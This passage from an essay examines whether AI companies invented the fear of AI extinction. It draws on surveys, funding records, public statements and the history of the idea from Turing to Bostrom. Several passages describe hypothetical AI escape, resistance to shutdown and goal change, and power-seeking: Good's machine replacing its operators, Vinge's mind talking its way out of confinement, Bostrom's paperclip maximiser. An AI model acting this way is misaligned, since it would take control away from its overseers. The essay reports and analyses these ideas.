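If the motive claim is right, researchers at companies should express more concern than researchers at universities, since the companies supposedly profit. The main AI Impacts figures don't test this because they combine the two groups, but they do make it unlikely that the concern comes mostly from companies. Universities produce most of the papers at the leading AI conferences, so company staff alone would have had difficulty supplying 38% or more of the answers.

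The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that university experts were more likely than experts at private companies to have little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly. If companies were the source of the alarm, one would expect roughly the reverse. But a professor might distrust companies without fearing extinction, for example because of biased hiring software, and might see the talk of extinction as another reason for distrust.

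### Who pays the universities?

A university post does not guarantee independence. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the way large technology companies fund research with the way tobacco companies used to. They searched the CVs of computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for signs of company funding. In the 2020 version, they could establish the funding of 83 faculty members who worked on AI, and 48 of them (58%) had received grants or fellowships from large technology companies.

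If that rate held among the 100 or so university AI scientists who signed the extinction statement, only about 40 would have taken no such money. The real number is probably higher, because the rate comes from four famous universities with close links to the industry, which are likely to get more of its money than most. The test is also strict, since it counts an old student fellowship from Microsoft the same as a large current grant.

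Company money wouldn't necessarily make academics more alarmed. Tobacco companies paid for research that cast doubt on the dangers of their product, and by that precedent company funding should make academics less alarmed. Most leaders of large technology companies were playing down the risk of extinction in these years, so a professor hoping for a grant from Meta or Amazon had little reason to sign. This argument applies less clearly to Google, because it funds a great deal of academic research and the head of its AI laboratory signed.

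Philanthropic money gives researchers a clearer incentive to raise alarm. Open Philanthropy gave CAIS more than $5 million in 2022 and about $4 million in 2023, and in 2016 it gave about $5.5 million to start the research centre that Russell leads at Berkeley. Its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, signed the statement. Recipients of such grants have the same stake in alarm as Bengio has had since he launched LawZero, but for most of them it isn't commercial.

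Safety grants can't account for most of the university signatories, many of whom became known for work in other parts of AI. Twelve of the university AI scientists on the May 2023 list appeared as emeritus or retired, including Hinton, Barto, the logic programming pioneer Robert Kowalski and the computer vision researcher David Lowe. Some may own technology shares, but retired researchers rarely need a grant or a promotion, and these scientists built their reputations by making AI work.

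### Statements since 2023

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, asked for much more than the extinction statement did. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

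Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had signed the 2023 statement with them, did not. A ban would stop the companies from building what several of them say they are trying to build, so it is hard to see the ban as a way to protect their market. The academics who signed both statements were therefore willing to support a measure that the companies would not accept. But the 2025 list, like the 2023 one, is a limited measure of opinion, and it can't show how many academics would support a ban.

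In September 2026 more warnings came from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quoted his post, which said AI developers sincerely thought the technology might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives and senior researchers toned down their fears for the press. Other employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then spoke out. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported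 that Paul Christiano, who had signed the 2023 statement as head of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Most of these people had a commercial stake, so they add little to the count of independent researchers. But their cases weaken the claim that commercial motives explain the fear, and they weaken it among company staff, where it looked strongest. Coxon gave up a career that had barely started, whereas Hinton was already due to retire. Coxon may have kept valuable shares in Anthropic, but publicly accusing the company of recklessness is unlikely to raise their price.

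## Is the concern older than the companies that build advanced AI?

The claim that AI companies invented the fear of extinction is the easiest part of the regulatory capture objection to check, because it depends mostly on dates. DeepMind started in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. An older company could have invented the fear, so it also matters where the early authors worked and who paid them.

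### Turing and Wiener

The idea that machines could take over appeared in satire and fiction long before anyone built a computer. Muehlhauser's timeline of the idea in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) begins with the English writer Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would come to rule the world and proposed destroying them all. In Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, robots kill every human but one. Neither is good evidence of serious concern, since Butler was at least half joking and Čapek was writing fiction.

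In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the mathematician Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He did not discuss whether people would survive this. Turing worked at the University of Manchester, and the BBC was a public broadcaster.

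Norbert Wiener, a mathematics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a fuller argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in the journal *Science*. He gave the example of a checkers program that learned from its own games. It could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, so its programmer no longer had complete control over it. Wiener thought much of the danger came from speed, because a machine might act so fast that people would not understand what it was doing until it was too late to stop it. People therefore had to be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" was the one they really wanted. A military machine trained on war games, for example, might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted.

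Wiener had adapted the article from a lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. He had no obvious commercial motive, and in 1947 he published a letter refusing to help an aircraft company with missile research. But his worry was narrower than the modern one. He thought Butler's prediction was coming nearer, but he expected the human brain to stay ahead of machines in some respects for a long time. Most of his examples involve machines that follow badly chosen goals literally. Such machines could do harm without being more intelligent than people.

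### Good's intelligence explosion

I.J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, supplied the argument that most later writers use. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected the machine of the title to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which was a good guess about the technology. His argument has four steps:

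1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still. There would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind.

The third step is the weak point. A machine could be better than any person at designing machines and still not be good enough to design one better than itself. Even if it could, each further improvement might be harder to find than the last, and the explosion would slow and then stop. Good also compared the machine with individual people, although large teams design computers.

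These steps include no claim that the machines would do harm. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine was the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat pointed out that people who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. They also tend to leave out the paper's first sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

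Good was mostly hopeful in 1965. Barrat thinks he wanted the machines to help with problems such as the nuclear arms race, having seen early computers help defeat Germany. Good expected people to fear and respect the machines, and perhaps even love them. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

Good also saw the danger. In 1959 he said that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Muehlhauser also quotes a 1970 paper in which Good asked for an association to study the subject and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. In the same paper, Good explained that switching off the power might not work because the machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying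 them well, and later replace them with robots.

Good's work at this time had government and university backing. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* cites a note in which he thanked a typist at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the American government. He later held a post at Oxford. He also had ties to IBM. The 1959 text was an IBM research lecture, and Barrat reports that IBM asked him in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network. IBM comes closest to being a company behind the idea, but there is no sign that it used Good's warning to sell computers or to ask for rules against its competitors.

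Barrat also reports that Good changed his mind. In 1998 Good wrote a short autobiography, in the third person, for an award from the IEEE Computer Society, a professional body. Recalling the first sentence of his 1965 paper, he wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make a takeover by machines impossible to prevent, and compared people to lemmings. He was retired by then and had nothing to gain from raising alarm. New Statesman (2023) repeated the passage, but its source is Barrat. Nobody read the autobiography aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got his copy from Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton. The find supported Barrat's existing belief that an intelligence explosion would end badly. But he quotes the text at some length, and Pendleton had told him about the change of mind before she found the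 document, so his report is probably accurate. Good's views changed less than Barrat suggests, because he had been writing about human extinction as a possible outcome since 1959.

### Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, thought Good had understood the intelligence explosion but not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and named the physical extinction of humanity as one possible result. He doubted anyone could keep such a machine confined, since a mind that thought a million times faster than its guards would eventually talk its way out. As a novelist he could profit from frightening futures, but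 he did not favour regulation, because he thought laws against such machines would only ensure that someone else built them first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, was 21 when he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length work on the problem, in June 2001. He wrote it for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity he had co-founded the year before. He argued that selfishness is a product of evolution, so an AI would not resent its makers or rebel against them as robots do in films, but it could still kill everyone by accident. He discussed a scenario where an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon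 and colleagues, later traced the institute's concern to Good's 1965 paper.

Yudkowsky thought in 2001 that good design could prevent this. He expected that making an AI friendly would take less than a tenth as much programming as building it. He was gloomier by the time he contributed a chapter to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). Yudkowsky (2006) opened a draft of the chapter by warning that people would "conclude too early that they understand" AI. In the chapter's best-known sentence, he wrote that an AI need not hate you to kill you, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

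Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, made a similar argument in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He asked readers to imagine a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. It might turn first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. It would also resist any attempt to change its goal, because it would then make fewer paperclips. A superintelligence with a good goal would protect that goal for the same reason, which is why Bostrom thought the choice of the first goal was so important.

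His 2014 book *Superintelligence* extended this reasoning to power. A machine can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has more money, computers and influence. A machine with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of producing mathematical proofs would both have a reason to seek power and to stop people from shutting them down. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued much the same in 2008. This argument, combined with the point that a machine's goals need not match human values, added a reason missing from Good's four steps to expect harm from very capable machines even if nobody intended it. The argument assumes that the machine pursues a goal consistently. Bostrom noted in 2003 that humans often have no single top goal, so the reasoning need not apply to them, and people still disagree about how well it applies to neural networks.

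The regulatory capture objection does not fit these writers' advice well. Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine soon, and Vinge thought prohibition was futile. In a 2001 table of contents, Yudkowsky put a minus sign beside regulation. Bostrom concluded in a 2003 paper that the safest course was probably to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons made with nanotechnology. The fear of extinction is therefore much older than the demand for licences that Ng objected to in 2023.

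### Founders who were already worried

The claim that the concern began with AI companies is false. Turing, Wiener, Good and Vinge had all published on it before any frontier AI company existed. Google was founded in 1998, slightly before Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's papers appeared, but neither man worked for it.

But companies can still promote an old idea for gain, just as the bootleggers in Yandle's story profited from an objection to drink that the Baptists already held. A company could also have made this concern famous, because until recently few AI researchers had paid much attention to it. Bengio told Obsolete that he first came across the idea only about a decade before 2023. He knew that other communities had been discussing it for at least fifteen years before that, but in machine learning "it was not a subject".

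But much of the publicity came before OpenAI. *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had no AI company to promote, warned that AI could end the human race. According to *Superintelligence FAQ*, Elon Musk called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and gave $10 million of his own money to study it. He announced the gift in January 2015, eleven months before he and Altman launched OpenAI.

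Several founders held the belief before they had a company to protect. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued in his 2008 doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence that people should start preparing for the dangers at once. Altman recommended Bostrom's book in a February 2015 post on the threat to humanity, and in a second part in March he asked governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI. He was then running Y Combinator, so he had money in many start-ups, but he had no AI laboratory. Dario Amodei is a less clear case, because he was already working for Google when he co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

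Altman's case also shows how quickly belief in the danger can mix with ambition. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that AI was almost certainly unstoppable and that it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. In the same email, which later came out in a lawsuit between them, he said their project would "aggressively support all regulation". That June he said publicly that AI would most likely destroy the world, though it would produce "great companies" first.

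Fear of AI extinction helped to create the companies that critics now accuse of inventing it. In 2023, Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind to get funding and with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Obsolete's interviewer described a pattern to Bengio in which someone worries about AI, decides that somebody is going to build it anyway, and sets out to build it first. When asked why the companies were pursuing a technology that most Americans polled did not want, Bengio suggested that it might make them very rich. But when the interviewer asked whether the motive was profit, he said no. He thought many of the people involved were quite aware of the risk and were betting that they could make machines both safe and very powerful.

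This history weakens the motive claim for Legg and Altman, because they voiced the belief before they had the commercial stake. But it strengthens the worry that a sincere founder might want the same law as a cynic who only wanted to shut out competitors. A founder who sincerely believes that AI could kill everyone, and that rivals are more careless, will want rules that stop the rivals but let the founder's own company continue.

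### Who paid the early institutes

Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes relied on people who had made their money in technology. The internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins funded the Singularity Institute when it opened in 2000. It first aimed to speed up AI development, and turned to the risks after Yudkowsky began to worry about them. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave it more than $1 million in total, starting in 2006. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who later backed LawZero, became another of its largest donors. Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, who had become rich by writing and consulting on computing.

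None of this money could have protected a frontier AI company before 2010, because there were none. After that, a small circle of donors both paid for the warnings and owned shares in the companies. Thiel and Tallinn invested in DeepMind, and Tallinn later invested in Anthropic. Tallinn has said that he invested in DeepMind partly to have a say over safety, though this is hard to check. Thiel has since become a harsh critic of Yudkowsky and of attempts to restrain AI, so he would be an unlikely participant in a plan to win regulation by spreading fear. Still, donors with commercial interests did help to sustain work on the subject while most of the field ignored it.

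### Gebru and Torres

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres built a broader criticism on this history. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they grouped seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which hopes to improve human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. They argue that these movements inspired the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do almost any intellectual task, and that the ideals behind it come from twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, people who expect utopia from AI and people who fear extinction from it share an ideology and often the same rich donors. Gebru and Torres say that talk of safety helps companies avoid answering for the harm their products already do.

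Gebru and Torres accept that the ideas came before the companies, and they blame the ideas for the companies. Parts of the record support them. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*. Muehlhauser traces many of the arguments that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later published to the Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list started in 1991. Bostrom, in his paperclip paper, also promises an end to disease and indefinitely long lives if the superintelligence has the right goals. Someone who believes AI can do all that has reason to want it as well as fear it.

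The account fits other people less well. Wiener ended his 1960 article by rejecting the assumption that rushing to use new powers always makes things better, which is hardly a transhumanist view. Bengio changed his mind mainly because of progress in chatbots.

The usual reply to Gebru and Torres is that an idea's source does not decide whether it is true. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were committed eugenicists, but scientists still use their statistical methods because anyone can check that they work. Similarly, a reader can look for the gap in Good's third step without knowing who funded his work. The reply is weaker for claims that outsiders cannot check. Nobody can verify an estimate that the chance of extinction is 10%, so readers have to rely partly on the judgement of the person who made it. It is reasonable to ask whether that person has spent years among people who share the same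 beliefs and donors.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on history. They say engineers can test a system designed for a defined task but cannot properly test one that is supposed to do everything, so researchers should stick to defined tasks. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a similar recommendation for different reasons, in a book calling for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.
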